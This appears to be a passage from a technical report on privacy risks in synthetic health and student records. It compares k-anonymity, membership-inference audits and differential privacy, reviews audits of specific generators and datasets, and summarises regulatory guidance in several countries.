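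### Real rows in a cancer registry and an Alzheimer's study

Adams and colleagues compared the same NHS-style sanitiser, also at k = 10, with five generators on their three patient datasets. The correlation score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a release preserves the relationships between columns. The two risk scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much better an attack does on people in the data than on people outside it.

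| | Sanitised, k = 10 | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation score, Alzheimer's study | 89 | 0 to 73 |
| Correlation score, Texas hospitals | 85 | 9 to 52 |
| Correlation score, German cancer registry | 97 | 0 to 82 |
| Risk of singling out a person, Alzheimer's study | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.12, leaving out one failed test |
| Risk of inferring an attribute, Texas hospitals | Up to 0.8 | Below 0.2 |

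The sanitised data preserved the relationships between columns much better in all three datasets, because the sanitiser publishes real rows. Those rows also give an attacker more information. Someone who knows several facts about a Texas patient can often find the patient's row and read off a fact they didn't know, which would explain the attribute risk of up to 0.8. The sensitive information was outside the demographic columns that the sanitiser protected.

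The shadow-model attacks gave a less clear comparison. Using the Texas data, Adams and colleagues found exposed outliers mainly in the synthetic version, whereas Stadler and colleagues had found three in the sanitised version. The choice of targets may explain the difference. Adams and colleagues attacked the records furthest from the average, which the sanitiser is most likely to delete or cap. Stadler and colleagues picked rows by hand, and some of these evidently survived sanitisation.

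In the Alzheimer's study, the sanitiser left too few records for the attack to run. Only 580 patients were available, and deleting everyone in a small group leaves little to publish from a dataset that size. A study of a rare disease would face the same problem, because when patients have few others like them, k-anonymity protects them mainly by leaving them out.

### Choosing between the two

A hospital that releases real records needs to limit how well attackers can match patients to rows, because a correct match reveals everything else in the row. A k-anonymity threshold does this for attackers who know only the quasi-identifiers. If membership itself is sensitive, as in a table from an HIV clinic, the hospital also needs a membership audit, because an attacker who can't tell which row belongs to a patient can still learn that the patient attends the clinic. For fully synthetic records,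 k is useful only for preparing the training data, and the hospital has to run attacks to find out what the release reveals.

A k-anonymity threshold is also easier for outsiders to verify than a membership audit. Anyone who downloads an anonymised table can count the records in each group, although they have to accept the hospital's list of quasi-identifiers or argue for a longer one. An outsider cannot repeat a membership audit without knowing who the members are, and a hospital that published their names would disclose what the audit is meant to protect. The hospital could let an independent auditor run the attacks inside its own systems, but readers would still have to trust the auditor.

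| | k-anonymity threshold | Membership audit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm measured | Matching a person to their row in a table of real records | Learning that a person's record was in the data |
| Attacker assumed | Knows the quasi-identifiers and nothing else | Knows the target's record, and sometimes the training procedure and similar real records |
| Worst case or average | Worst case over patients, but only for that attacker | Usually an average over the people tested, unless the auditor targets the most exposed; covers only the attacks tried |
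| Who can check it | Anyone with the table and the list of quasi-identifiers | The data holder, or an auditor with access to the real records |
| Cost in usefulness | Less precise values and deleted records, rising with the number of quasi-identifiers | None from the attack itself, but it needs held-out records, and fixing a leak may remove detail |

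## What does differential privacy add to an audit?

A membership audit covers only the attacks the auditor tried. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet. This guarantee holds only if the software works as the proof assumes, and audits have repeatedly found software that does not.

### The limit on every attacker

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A generator M satisfies differential privacy with parameters epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases,

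P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Let D be the dataset with the person's record, and let S contain every release that would lead a given attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's TPR and the one on the right is the FPR, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This holds whatever the attacker's method, reference data or computing power. Applying the definition to the releases that lead to the answer "non-member" gives a second inequality, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. If δ is 0, adding the two shows that accuracy on a balanced test can be at most

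e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The AUC has the same upper limit. The last column of the table uses the clinic's population, in which one person in 20 is a member.

| Epsilon (δ = 0) | Highest accuracy | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest share of positive guesses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 5.5% | 74% |
| 10 | Above 99.9% | Above 99.9% | 99.9% |

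Differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.1 guarantees that any attack on any patient will perform close to chance. At an epsilon of 10, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, so safety has to be shown with other evidence.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on δ. Suppose the clinic published each patient's full record with a probability of 1%. That release would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, yet it would expose about 100 of the 10,000 patients.

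The meaning of epsilon also depends on how the two datasets differ. According to *What do you want from theory alone?*, the PrivBayes guarantee covers datasets that differ by replacing one record, while MST's covers adding or removing one. Replacing a record amounts to one removal and one addition, so an add-or-remove epsilon of 1 guarantees only an epsilon of 2 under replacement, and the accuracy limit rises from 73% to 88%. Similarly, if the guarantee covers single rows and a patient's five admissions fill five rows, an epsilon of 1 per row becomes 5 for the patient, and the limit rises to 99.3%.

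The limits in the table assume the worst possible mechanism with a given epsilon, but some kinds of noise protect people better. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) describes Gaussian noise by a single number, μ. Attacking the release is then as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. For the paper's setting of ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, μ was 0.45, which limits an attack's accuracy to about 59%.

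The difference can be much larger at high values of epsilon. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to calculate the risk of several kinds of attack. In SYNTHIA's interview *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, two of the researchers give an example in which the standard conversion puts the maximum risk at 99% and theirs puts it at 26%. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier for the generator's epsilon and the kind of noise it adds.

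### From an attack back to epsilon

The inequalities also work in reverse, because the generator's true epsilon must be large enough to allow whatever TPR and FPR an attack achieves. An audit therefore gives a lower limit on leakage, and the proof gives an upper limit.

The attack described earlier that was strong on a few people had a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.01%. Its accuracy is 50.5%, which requires an epsilon of only 0.02. But its TPR is 100 times its FPR, which requires an epsilon of at least ln(100), or 4.6. An auditor who converted only the accuracy would understate the leak by a factor of more than 200.

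The estimate of 4.6 does not account for sampling error. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the FPR is based on a single false alarm. The 95% confidence intervals extend down to 0.81% for the TPR and up to 0.056% for the FPR, and the logarithm of the ratio of these limits gives a corrected estimate of about 2.7. If the attack had made no false alarms, the uncorrected estimate would be infinite, and the corrected one would be about 3.1. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, recommends using an upper confidence limit on the FPR for this reason.

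These intervals treat the 20,000 people as independent trials, although all their results depend on one trained generator. The coin-toss test of Amin and colleagues avoids this problem. To test a claimed epsilon, the auditor replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). With 100 correct guesses out of 101, the test would rule out any epsilon below about 3.0 at the 5% level.

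The more common method is to train the generator thousands of times, with and without one target record. The number of runs still limits what the auditor can show. With 1,000 test runs of each kind, even an attack that never makes a mistake establishes a lower bound on epsilon of only a little under 6, so it could not reveal that software claiming an epsilon of 10 actually has an epsilon of 20.

A low estimate is hard to interpret because the attack may be weak. *What do you want from theory alone?* reports audits of three generators set to an epsilon of 4. A shadow-model attack on the released data gave an estimate of 2.6 for PrivBayes and zero for both MST and DPWGAN, a GAN trained with noise. Attacks that could also inspect the models or, for DPWGAN, interfere with training gave estimates of about 3 for all three. Outsiders lack this access when a hospital publishes only the synthetic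 records, so the risk from its release may be lower than 3, but an estimate of zero from the released data cannot show how much lower.

Ganev and colleagues came closest to the proven limit, measuring a μ of 0.43 when the limit was 0.45. They trained 10,000 models on an artificial dataset of ten identical records, adding one very different record for half of the models, and gave the attacker the models' internal counts. Earlier audits at an epsilon of 1 had found nothing, partly because of how they chose the attack's threshold. An audit like Ganev's checks the software under the worst conditions and does not measure the risk to real patients.

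### Software that breaks its promise

Stadler and colleagues attacked outliers and found a serious fault in two generators, PrivBayes and PATEGAN, that were set to an epsilon of 0.1. They calculated that the privacy gain should be at least 0.89, using a loose formula by Yeom and colleagues. The limit in the table implies a minimum of 0.95. Two of the five Texas outliers had a gain below 0.1, which means the attacker was right more than 95% of the time instead of at most 52.5%. Accuracy that high requires an epsilon of at least 2.9, about 30 times the claimed value.

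The cause was the leak described earlier, in which the software read column ranges and categories from the private data, a step the proof does not cover. Once Stadler and colleagues supplied these separately, most of the outliers had the promised protection. A few still fell short, and they could not fully explain why.

*What do you want from theory alone?* found the same fault in four of the six implementations it audited, and the attack's AUC was at least 0.95 in these cases. The audits also found other faults:

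- One version of DPWGAN reused the same random seed, so its "random" noise was the same every time.
- An older version of the DataSynthesizer library added about half the noise it should have. At claimed epsilons of 1 and 2, the audit measured 2.03 and 3.92.
- A DPWGAN entry in a US government competition let the size of the private dataset affect how long training ran. With an unusual setting and a claimed epsilon of 0.1, the audit measured about 36. Experts had reviewed the code for the competition and found no violation.

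The choice of attack also mattered here. In 24 experiments on the released data, a shadow-model attack detected violations in 16. Distance to the nearest synthetic record detected only seven of those, and its AUC was close to 0.5 in the other nine. In those nine, the near-chance score and small epsilon would both have misled a data holder who relied on the distance check.

Each experiment in these audits required training 10,000 models, which took between 35 minutes and 14 hours on a 32-core server for a small census table. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation. It runs the software on two datasets that differ in one record, with identical randomness, and compares the internal steps. Any step that should not depend on the private data must be the same in both runs, and no quantity may change by more than the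 bound used to set the noise.

Researchers found 13 privacy violations in 12 libraries. Synthcity's version of PrivBayes could set the noise to zero. The MOSTLY AI engine ran two noisy calculations on a column but counted the privacy loss of only one. The dpmm library took the range of each column from the data if the user did not supply it. Two months later, Ganev and colleagues said dpmm had no known faults. The range fault probably did not affect their results, since it would have made the record they added easy to detect.

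Cebere and colleagues warn that passing their test does not prove that software is correct, because a fault may appear only on data that nobody tried. But unlike an audit of a release, an audit of software can use invented records, so anyone can repeat it.

### Attacks on noisy tables of counts

MST and PrivBayes are both marginal-based generators. A marginal is a table of counts for one column or a few columns together, such as the number of patients in each combination of age group and diagnosis. The generator chooses a set of these tables, adds noise to the counts, and produces synthetic records that fit them. Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, designed an attack that exploits this method:

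1. Run the generator about 50 times on reference data, stopping each run once it has chosen its tables.
2. Record how often it chooses each table.
3. For each table, divide the share of synthetic records that match the target by the share of reference records that do.
4. Add up these ratios, giving more weight to the tables the generator chose more often.

Suppose the generator usually measures age together with diagnosis, and the target is a 34-year-old with gout. If 0.4% of the synthetic records and 0.2% of the reference records describe such a person, the age-diagnosis table contributes a ratio of 2. The attack resembles DOMIAS, but it compares densities only in the combinations of columns that the generator is likely to have preserved.

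Golob and colleagues tested it on randomly chosen people in a demographic dataset, with 1,000 training records and an epsilon of 10. They compared it with a shadow-model attack that used 4,000 practice datasets. The times are processor time.

| Generator | New attack: AUC | New attack: time | Shadow models: AUC | Shadow models: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.61 | 14 minutes | 0.60 | 1.8 days |
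| PrivBayes | 0.58 | 11 seconds | 0.57 | 6.4 hours |
| Private-GSD | 0.61 | 6 minutes | 0.50 | 8.9 days |

The AUC differences for MST and PrivBayes are too small to matter, since results varied by about 0.1 between trials. The attack mainly saves time. A hospital could run it before every release, and an outsider who knows the generator and has similar data could run it on a laptop. DOMIAS did no better than guessing on the same data.

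All of these results are consistent with the guarantee, because an epsilon of 10 permits an AUC of almost 1. Even an epsilon of about 0.45 would permit an AUC of 0.61. Either the noise protects typical people far better than the proof guarantees, or stronger attacks have yet to be found, and the experiment cannot show which. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the attack, warns that leakage becomes unambiguous when epsilon is too high. That version of the attack targeted whole households and won a competition in which epsilon ranged from 1 to 1,000.

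### Is the noise worth its cost?

Zhumagambetov and colleagues found that their attacks on synthetic intensive-care records failed above 500 training samples. They argue that adding differential privacy to such generators would make the data less useful without making them more private. They point out that the noise it adds can make training unstable, and that developers often choose a high epsilon to keep the data useful. They cite a set of synthetic financial documents with a claimed epsilon of 8 that contained real names and phone numbers.

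The argument is persuasive only if their attacks would have found any leak worth preventing, and several of them failed even on the training data. Differential privacy's guarantee also covers future attacks, and Zhumagambetov and colleagues themselves expect the safety margin they found to shrink as attacks improve. The financial documents are weak evidence against differential privacy as such, because an epsilon of 8 lets an attacker be right more than 99.9% of the time. The names also appeared in public company filings, so finding them does not show that the model learned them from the private data.

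They are right that the cost can be high. In the Texas data, Stadler and colleagues trained classifiers to predict risk of death:

| Training data | 1,000 patients | 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| BayNet, no formal privacy | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| PrivBayes, epsilon 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

With 5,000 patients, the noise reduced accuracy by only half a point, because the noise stays the same size while the counts grow. Some simple statistics were much less accurate. The true average accommodation charge was about $10,000, but PrivBayes at an epsilon of 10 had an error of $621,000 with safely chosen column ranges and $34,000 with ranges taken from the private data.

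Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for patients in rare groups. In a simple version of the method, the generator adds noise with an average size of 1/ε to each count. At an epsilon of 0.1, that is about 10 patients. A count of 300 people with high blood pressure is still useful with that much noise, but a single patient with a rare disorder can't be distinguished from it. A generator that measures 20 tables must divide its epsilon among them. If a total of 1 is split evenly, each table gets 0.05, and the average error is 20 patients.

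A better algorithm can reduce this damage but cannot remove it. If epsilon is 0.1 for one patient, it is 0.5 for a group of five. No one analyzing the release could then tell with more than 62% accuracy whether the training data included those five patients. For a group of 50, the limit is 99.3%. When only a handful of patients have a rare disease, the guarantee that hides each patient also hides the disease. Cormode and colleagues suggest that a secure data environment may suit such data better than a synthetic release.

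## What have audits of synthetic student records found?

Most audits of synthetic student records have reported attack scores close to random guessing, but several were unlikely to detect a leak even if there was one. In one audit, almost half of the settings tested failed on privacy, and some of those failures were probably due to chance.

School datasets usually cover far fewer people than hospital datasets. *Cyclic Adaptive Private Synthesis for Sharing Real-World Data in Education* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) used data from seventh-grade mathematics students at one Japanese school, with 105, 111 and 115 students in three successive years. In a group that small, one student can noticeably change what a generator learns, and an auditor has few people to test.

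Student data also tend to be activity logs. ACT-MOOC, a public dataset from online courses, has 121,682 clicks by 2,000 learners, or about 61 each. As with a patient's repeated admissions, a per-row privacy guarantee weakens as a person's rows add up, so an epsilon of 0.1 per click becomes about 6 for a learner with 61 clicks. An audit of a log has to use all of a learner's clicks to test whether that learner was in the training data. *Finding Connections* points out that attacks on single tables assume each record is an independent row of fixed length, an assumption that doesn't hold for logs.

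As with hospital data, what membership reveals depends on whom the dataset covers. If it covers only students with learning disabilities, membership reveals that a student has one. Students who withdrew are a sensitive group in many datasets, and they are also the students researchers most want to study.

### PEARL's 96 settings

Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *PEARL*, tested differentially private synthetic versions of six public educational datasets. They defined 96 settings, each a combination of dataset, generator, epsilon and random seed, and approved a release only if it passed every check that applied to it. The privacy check was a nearest-distance attack. A release failed if the attack's AUC exceeded 0.55 or if any synthetic record exactly copied a real one.

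| Dataset | People | Releases approved | Attack AUC of approved releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD (Open University courses) | 1,820 | 6 | 0.462 to 0.494 |
| UCI 697 (dropout in higher education) | 2,100 | 3 | 0.470 to 0.489 |
| ACT-MOOC (online course clicks) | 2,000 | 3 | 0.485 to 0.491 |
| UCI 856 (student performance) | 101 | 0 | |
| ASSISTments and EdNet (answers to exercises) | Not stated | 0 | |

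Only 12 settings passed. Of the other 84, 45 failed because their AUC was above 0.55, and 34 failed because the synthetic data were of little or no use for prediction, often because a whole outcome group had disappeared. Some settings failed more than one check.

Researchers use exercise datasets to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Models trained on real sequences had an F1 score of about 0.61, while models trained on synthetic ones scored 0. This failure was unrelated to privacy, because the synthetic sequences listed which skill a student practised but not whether the answer was right. A version without privacy noise failed too.

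Meng and colleagues attacked whole learners in ACT-MOOC but single rows in OULAD. OULAD has 2,121 rows, one per course enrolment, for 1,820 students, so at most 301 students have more than one row. The researchers kept all of a student's rows on the same side of the split between members and non-members, but their row-level attack did not combine the evidence from those rows, as an attacker could.

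### What shuffled labels can check

Before trusting the attack, Meng and colleagues shuffled the labels that say who is a member and ran the evaluation again. Shuffled labels carry no information about membership, so an AUC well above 0.5 would mean that the evaluation itself was faulty. The AUCs for the four datasets they checked ranged from 0.476 to 0.505, within the allowed 0.10 of chance.

This check guards against false alarms. Unlike a positive control, it cannot show that the attack would detect a real leak, because an attack that ignores the synthetic data would also pass. The tolerance is also loose, since a procedure that scored 0.58 on shuffled labels would count as valid but would then tend to reject safe releases at the 0.55 limit.

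They also tried two stronger attacks on four OULAD settings, with five random seeds each. One used eight shadow models and the other approximated a likelihood-ratio test. Neither attack changed whether a setting passed. The highest AUC in a single run was 0.585, for PATE-GAN at an epsilon of 10, but that setting averaged 0.510 over the five seeds, so it still passed.

The spread between those five runs matters more than the average. The standard deviation was 0.047, which is what random scores would give with only about 75 members and 75 non-members. Either the attack tested a small sample of students or the results varied widely between training runs. Either way, a single run could easily fall on the wrong side of 0.55, and would exceed it about one time in seven if the true AUC were 0.5.

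In earlier work, a group that included the same three researchers found another reason to be cautious about near-chance results on OULAD. Meng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Private Training in Educational Prediction Beyond Utility and Privacy Audit* (2026), attacked models that predict which students will fail or withdraw. The attack's AUC was 0.506 against a small neural network trained without privacy protection and 0.503 against the private versions. They concluded that the attack was already weak without protection, so its failure against the private versions did not show that the noise added in training had protected anyone.

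### Can luck explain the failures?

The 0.55 limit is the same for every dataset, but chance affects the AUC more when the attack tests fewer people. The table shows how often an attack with random scores would exceed the limit.

| Members | Non-members | Standard deviation of the AUC | Chance of exceeding 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 19% |
| 80 | 20 | 0.073 | 25% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 11% |
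| 200 | 200 | 0.029 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | Below 0.01% |

With the 101 records of UCI 856 split in half, a release that leaks nothing would fail the rule about one time in five. If the true AUC were 0.60, the release would still pass about one time in five. Keeping false failures at 5% would require a limit of about 0.595 for this dataset.

If Meng and colleagues ran their four main private generators at all five values of epsilon on UCI 856, about four of those 20 settings would fail by chance. That would account for only a few of the 45 failures. The number of chance failures could be much higher if every setting used the same split of students, because an unlucky split would affect them all.

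Meng and colleagues attribute the privacy failures mainly to settings with a low epsilon. A leak should produce the opposite pattern, since a lower epsilon means more noise and should push the AUC towards 0.5. Sampling error does not explain the pattern, because random scores give an AUC above 0.55 as often at an epsilon of 10 as at an epsilon of 0.5. Part of the pattern may reflect the choice of settings, since three of the five epsilon values used for tables were 2 or lower. The paper does not report a failure rate for each value.

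The split between members and non-members is another possible cause. When the noise is heavy, a student's distance to the nearest synthetic record depends mostly on how typical the student is. If the members are by chance slightly more typical than the non-members, they will lie closer to the output of every noisy generator, and the AUC will be above 0.5 without any leak. All 12 AUCs for the approved releases are below 0.5, which hints at an imbalance in the opposite direction. If each AUC were equally likely to fall above or below 0.5, independently of the others, all 12 would fall below it once in 4,096 times.

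Shuffling the labels cannot reveal an uneven split of typical and unusual students, because it mixes them evenly between the groups. A better control would score the same students against synthetic data from a generator trained on none of them. Any AUC far from 0.5 would then come from the split. Without that control, and without an AUC and a confidence interval for each setting, the 45 failures do not establish 45 leaks. Even real leaks would not show that the privacy guarantees were broken, because an epsilon as low as 0.5 allows an AUC of 0.62.

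### Students who withdrew

PEARL includes checks on whether the synthetic data still contain students who withdrew and whether models trained on the data identify those students equally well across groups. For OULAD, the limit was a gap of 0.20 between the groups with the highest and lowest recall, the share of withdrawn students whom a model correctly identifies. MST at an epsilon of 10 passed with an average gap of 0.182, while PATE-GAN failed in three of five runs. The real data would also have failed, with a gap of 0.261 between socioeconomic groups.

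However, the privacy attack's AUC covers all students together, so it does not show whether those who withdrew are more exposed than others. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) describes a way to test this. The auditor draws the targets from a chosen pool, such as withdrawn students, and measures whether belonging to that pool brings extra risk. The method was designed for text, where the attack scores measure shared word sequences and similarity of meaning, but the same procedure works for tables.

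Luck is again a problem when the pool is small. With 100 withdrawn members and 100 withdrawn non-members, random scores give an AUC above 0.55 about 11% of the time. A near-chance result for the pool would also be uninformative if the generator had dropped withdrawn students, so the auditor should check that the synthetic data includes them before counting the result in the release's favour.

### Sleep and stress in first-year students

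LEMURS, a study at the University of Vermont, has followed about 600 first-year students with weekly surveys and with rings that record sleep and heart rate. In *Aim high, stay private* (2026), Ghasemizade, Lovato and colleagues made synthetic versions of two LEMURS datasets, one with 108 columns of mostly survey answers and one with 19 columns of mostly ring measurements. They tried three differentially private generators (AIM, MST and PATECTGAN) at seven values of epsilon from 1 to 100. They preferred AIM, which concentrates its privacy budget on the relationships that matter for a chosen analysis, and recommended an epsilon of 5.

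They first showed that removing names had not made the real data safe. They linked four rows between the two datasets by matching the week, the stress score and a similar sleep time.

In an earlier version of the work, *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) ran a nearest-distance membership attack on the four linked rows in each dataset at an epsilon of 10. The attack did slightly better than chance on one target and no better than chance on the others. For the 2026 version, they attacked ten random rows per dataset at an epsilon of 5, and the results were again close to chance. They switched to random targets because, they argued, an audit should ideally cover every record. But ten random rows fall far short of that and are less likely to include an exposed student than rows already known to be linkable.

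The more serious problem is that they trained AIM once on the full dataset and then drew 200 synthetic datasets per target without retraining. If every draw came from a generator trained on everyone, the attack had no synthetic data from a generator trained without the target to compare against, and it would have scored at chance even if the generator had copied its training data.

The formal guarantee does not fill the gap because it covers only one row, which is one student's entry for one week. An epsilon of 5 is already a weak limit on privacy loss, and it would rise to 50 for a student with ten entries. Ghasemizade and colleagues acknowledge that they protect rows rather than whole students.

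The synthetic data preserved some findings better than others. A model trained to predict stress from the survey data explained 71% of the variation when trained on real records and 64% when trained on synthetic ones at an epsilon of 5. In the real ring data, each hour of sleep below a student's own average was associated with a stress score 0.89 points higher. In the synthetic ring data at an epsilon of 5, the estimate was 0.33 points.

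### Protecting whole students in a small school

Ito, Hsu and Ogata chose the student as the unit of privacy in both of their 2026 papers. In the first, they reduced each student's activity log to three levels of study time, recorded for four times of day over 17 weeks. They pretrained part of the generator on 100,000 artificial students simulated by language models, then updated that part with the synthetic output after each year's private release. Later years can therefore benefit from earlier ones without further privacy loss, as long as no student appears in more than one year. The synthetic data became more useful for prediction over the three years, but one measure of quality became slightly worse.

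Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, used a simpler method on 120 students a year. They computed a few noisy statistics with an epsilon of 1 and had language models write programs that generate records matching those statistics. Four researchers analysed the synthetic data and could then ask the school's data holder to run their code on the real data. They made 25 requests. The real data mostly confirmed the findings in one, partly confirmed them in 16 and did not confirm them in eight.

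The results computed from real data had no added noise, so they could leak information about individual students. To measure this, Ito and colleagues ran each analysis on 64 resampled datasets that included a given student and 64 that did not, then tried to infer from the outputs whether the student was included. They judged the leak moderate. The outputs from one researcher's requests were short but leaked far more than the other researchers' outputs. That researcher was looking for causal relationships with a method sensitive to outliers. A data holder who limits only the number or length of outputs would miss this risk.

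Small numbers affect these estimates too. If the auditors tested all 120 students and every attack were pure guesswork, the attacker would still appear to have an advantage of 0.2 or more on the most exposed student. Ito and colleagues also warn that their attack may be too weak and so underestimate the risk.

### Accuracy when the attack finds nobody

Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling While Privacy Preserving*, evaluated three generators without differential privacy on educational datasets of 1,000, 480 and 64 records. Their distance attack on CTGAN's version of the largest dataset had an accuracy of 0.79 but a precision of 0, because it correctly identified no members. Its accuracy was high only because most of the people tested were non-members.

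Their grading scheme treated an attack accuracy between 0.5 and 0.8 as moderate privacy and anything higher as poor, so a release could get a worse grade because an attack had failed to identify any members. The version of the 64-record dataset generated by a Gaussian copula, a statistical model, received the worst grade because the attack's accuracy was 0.83, even though its precision was 0.

On the 480-record dataset, an attack on data from another statistical model reached a precision of 0.82 at one threshold, when only about 24% of the people tested were members. Its accuracy was the same as for labelling nobody a member, so it can have labelled only a few people as members. Liu and colleagues could have repeated the test with other splits to find out whether those few people were exposed or the attack had guessed correctly by chance.

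### What k-anonymity costs

Education researchers have long released real records under k-anonymity. In *An Approach to Improve k-Anonymization Practices in Educational Data Mining* (2024), Stinar, Xiong and Bosch measured how much this reduces the data's usefulness on five datasets of 115 to 649 records. With k = 5, each group must contain at least five students, so a dataset of 115 students can have at most 23 distinct groups and keeps little detail. They changed the procedure to blur the columns least useful for prediction first and leave the most useful ones intact, which improved prediction accuracy by an average of 30.59% over ordinary k-anonymisation. The method keeps the same k, so it does not weaken the limit on matching students to rows. The gain depends on choosing the prediction task in advance, and the data may be less useful for other questions.

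Stinar and colleagues note that the Open University dataset (OULAD) was k-anonymised with k = 5 before its release. Both audits by Meng and colleagues therefore used data in which the records of the most identifiable students had already been blurred or removed. A university's raw records are likely to include more unusual students, so the near-chance scores on OULAD may not apply to a generator trained on those records.

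## What evidence do regulators and data custodians require before release?

Regulators generally ask data holders to show that the risk of identifying anyone is remote, but let them choose the test. The UK and Singapore authorities name membership inference as a risk of synthetic data, but neither sets a score that an audit must meet. The numerical limits in use come mostly from research papers and older rules for anonymised records.

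### Guidance in the UK, Singapore and South Korea

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does not assume that synthetic data are anonymous. Their status depends on whether someone could infer the original personal information from them. The ICO's *Privacy enhancing technologies* (2023) warns that some generators are vulnerable to membership-inference attacks. It suggests protecting outliers by removing them or using differential privacy, but does not set a limit on how successful an attack may be.

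The burden of proving that synthetic records are not personal data is on the hospital. DARE UK's *Are synthetic health data 'personal data'?* summarises a legal review commissioned by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA. The review found that regulators and lawyers presume synthetic data made from real patient records to be personal data unless someone shows that the risk of identification is remote.

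The ICO also warns that privacy loss accumulates when an organisation publishes new data about the same people. In its example, each yearly update uses an epsilon of 1, so after five years the total is 5 and the limit on an attacker's accuracy has risen from 73% to 99.3%. A hospital that audits each year's synthetic release separately could therefore miss what the releases reveal together.

The *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024, revised July 2026) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) recommends five steps: know the data, prepare them, generate the synthetic version, assess the risk and manage the remaining risk. The risk assessment should simulate attacks, including membership inference. The PDPC acknowledges that no numerical threshold is universally accepted, and tells organisations to set their own before generating data.

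The annex to the PDPC's guide gives five examples of ways to test a release, contributed by companies, researchers and public agencies. The PDPC requires none of them. One uses DOMIAS for membership inference and targets people with rare values, because random targets may understate the risk. Another plants artificial records in the training data and measures how close the synthetic records come to them. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has published a translation of the guide's 2024 edition as *Propuesta de guía sobre la generación de datos sintéticos*.

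Under the South Korean regulator's guide, as translated by Pilgram and colleagues, fully synthetic data may be anonymous or pseudonymous, depending on how safe the data holder has shown them to be. The guide requires both quantitative and qualitative checks. Korean law still treats pseudonymous data as personal information, so a weak test result restricts who may use the data. *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* compares the British, Singaporean and Korean guidance and concludes that the exact metrics and thresholds are still a matter for research.

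### Anonymity under European and US law

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. To decide whether data are anonymous, a data holder must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, taking into account the cost and time involved. The regulation mentions neither membership inference nor a numerical limit.

On 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-413/23 P that coded data are not personal data for everyone in all cases. An EU agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to a consultancy. The court held that such data may be personal for the agency, which holds the key, but anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to identify the writers. However, the agency's duty to tell people about such recipients depends on whether the agency itself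 can identify those people when it collects the data.

The reasoning in the case also applies to a hospital that keeps the training records and releases only the synthetic ones, although the case was not about synthetic data. In *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an interview from SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data, two researchers argue that a dataset can be anonymous in one setting and personal in another. They would assess what other information an attacker could obtain, what the attacker would gain, and how much effort the attack would take. They also say that hospitals hesitate to share synthetic data because regulators have not defined "anonymous enough". The European Data Protection Board's 2026 draft guidelines also make anonymity depend on the recipient.

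European regulators often divide identification risk into singling a person out, linking records about the same person, and inferring new facts about them. Sources classify membership inference differently within this scheme. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses it as the test for linkability, while the PDPC lists it as a fourth risk. A hospital could therefore complete a three-part assessment without running a membership attack.

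There is also no settled standard for how capable an attacker the audit should assume. The same paper uses the UK's "motivated intruder" test, which assumes a determined, competent person who need not be a specialist. Few such people would train 2,000 shadow generators. Some custodians do prepare for more capable attackers. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic health data, real regulatory challenge* reports that specialists at the UK's Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD) have tested whether skilled hackers could re-identify someone in synthetic datasets.

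In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital share records as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier, or if a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert must consider whether the expected recipients could identify people from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. The rule doesn't mention synthetic data or membership inference, and the US health department has declined to define "very small" with a number. An expert could use a membership audit as evidence, but the rule doesn't require one.

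| | Standard | Membership inference named? | Number set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, ICO | Risk of identification is remote | Yes | No |
| Singapore, PDPC | Risk is below a limit the organisation chooses | Yes | No, but it lists examples |
| South Korea | Quantitative and qualitative checks of safety | Not in the general requirement | No agreed threshold |
| EU, GDPR | Identification is not reasonably likely | No | No |
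| US, HIPAA expert determination | Risk is "very small" | No | No |

### What thirteen experts agreed on

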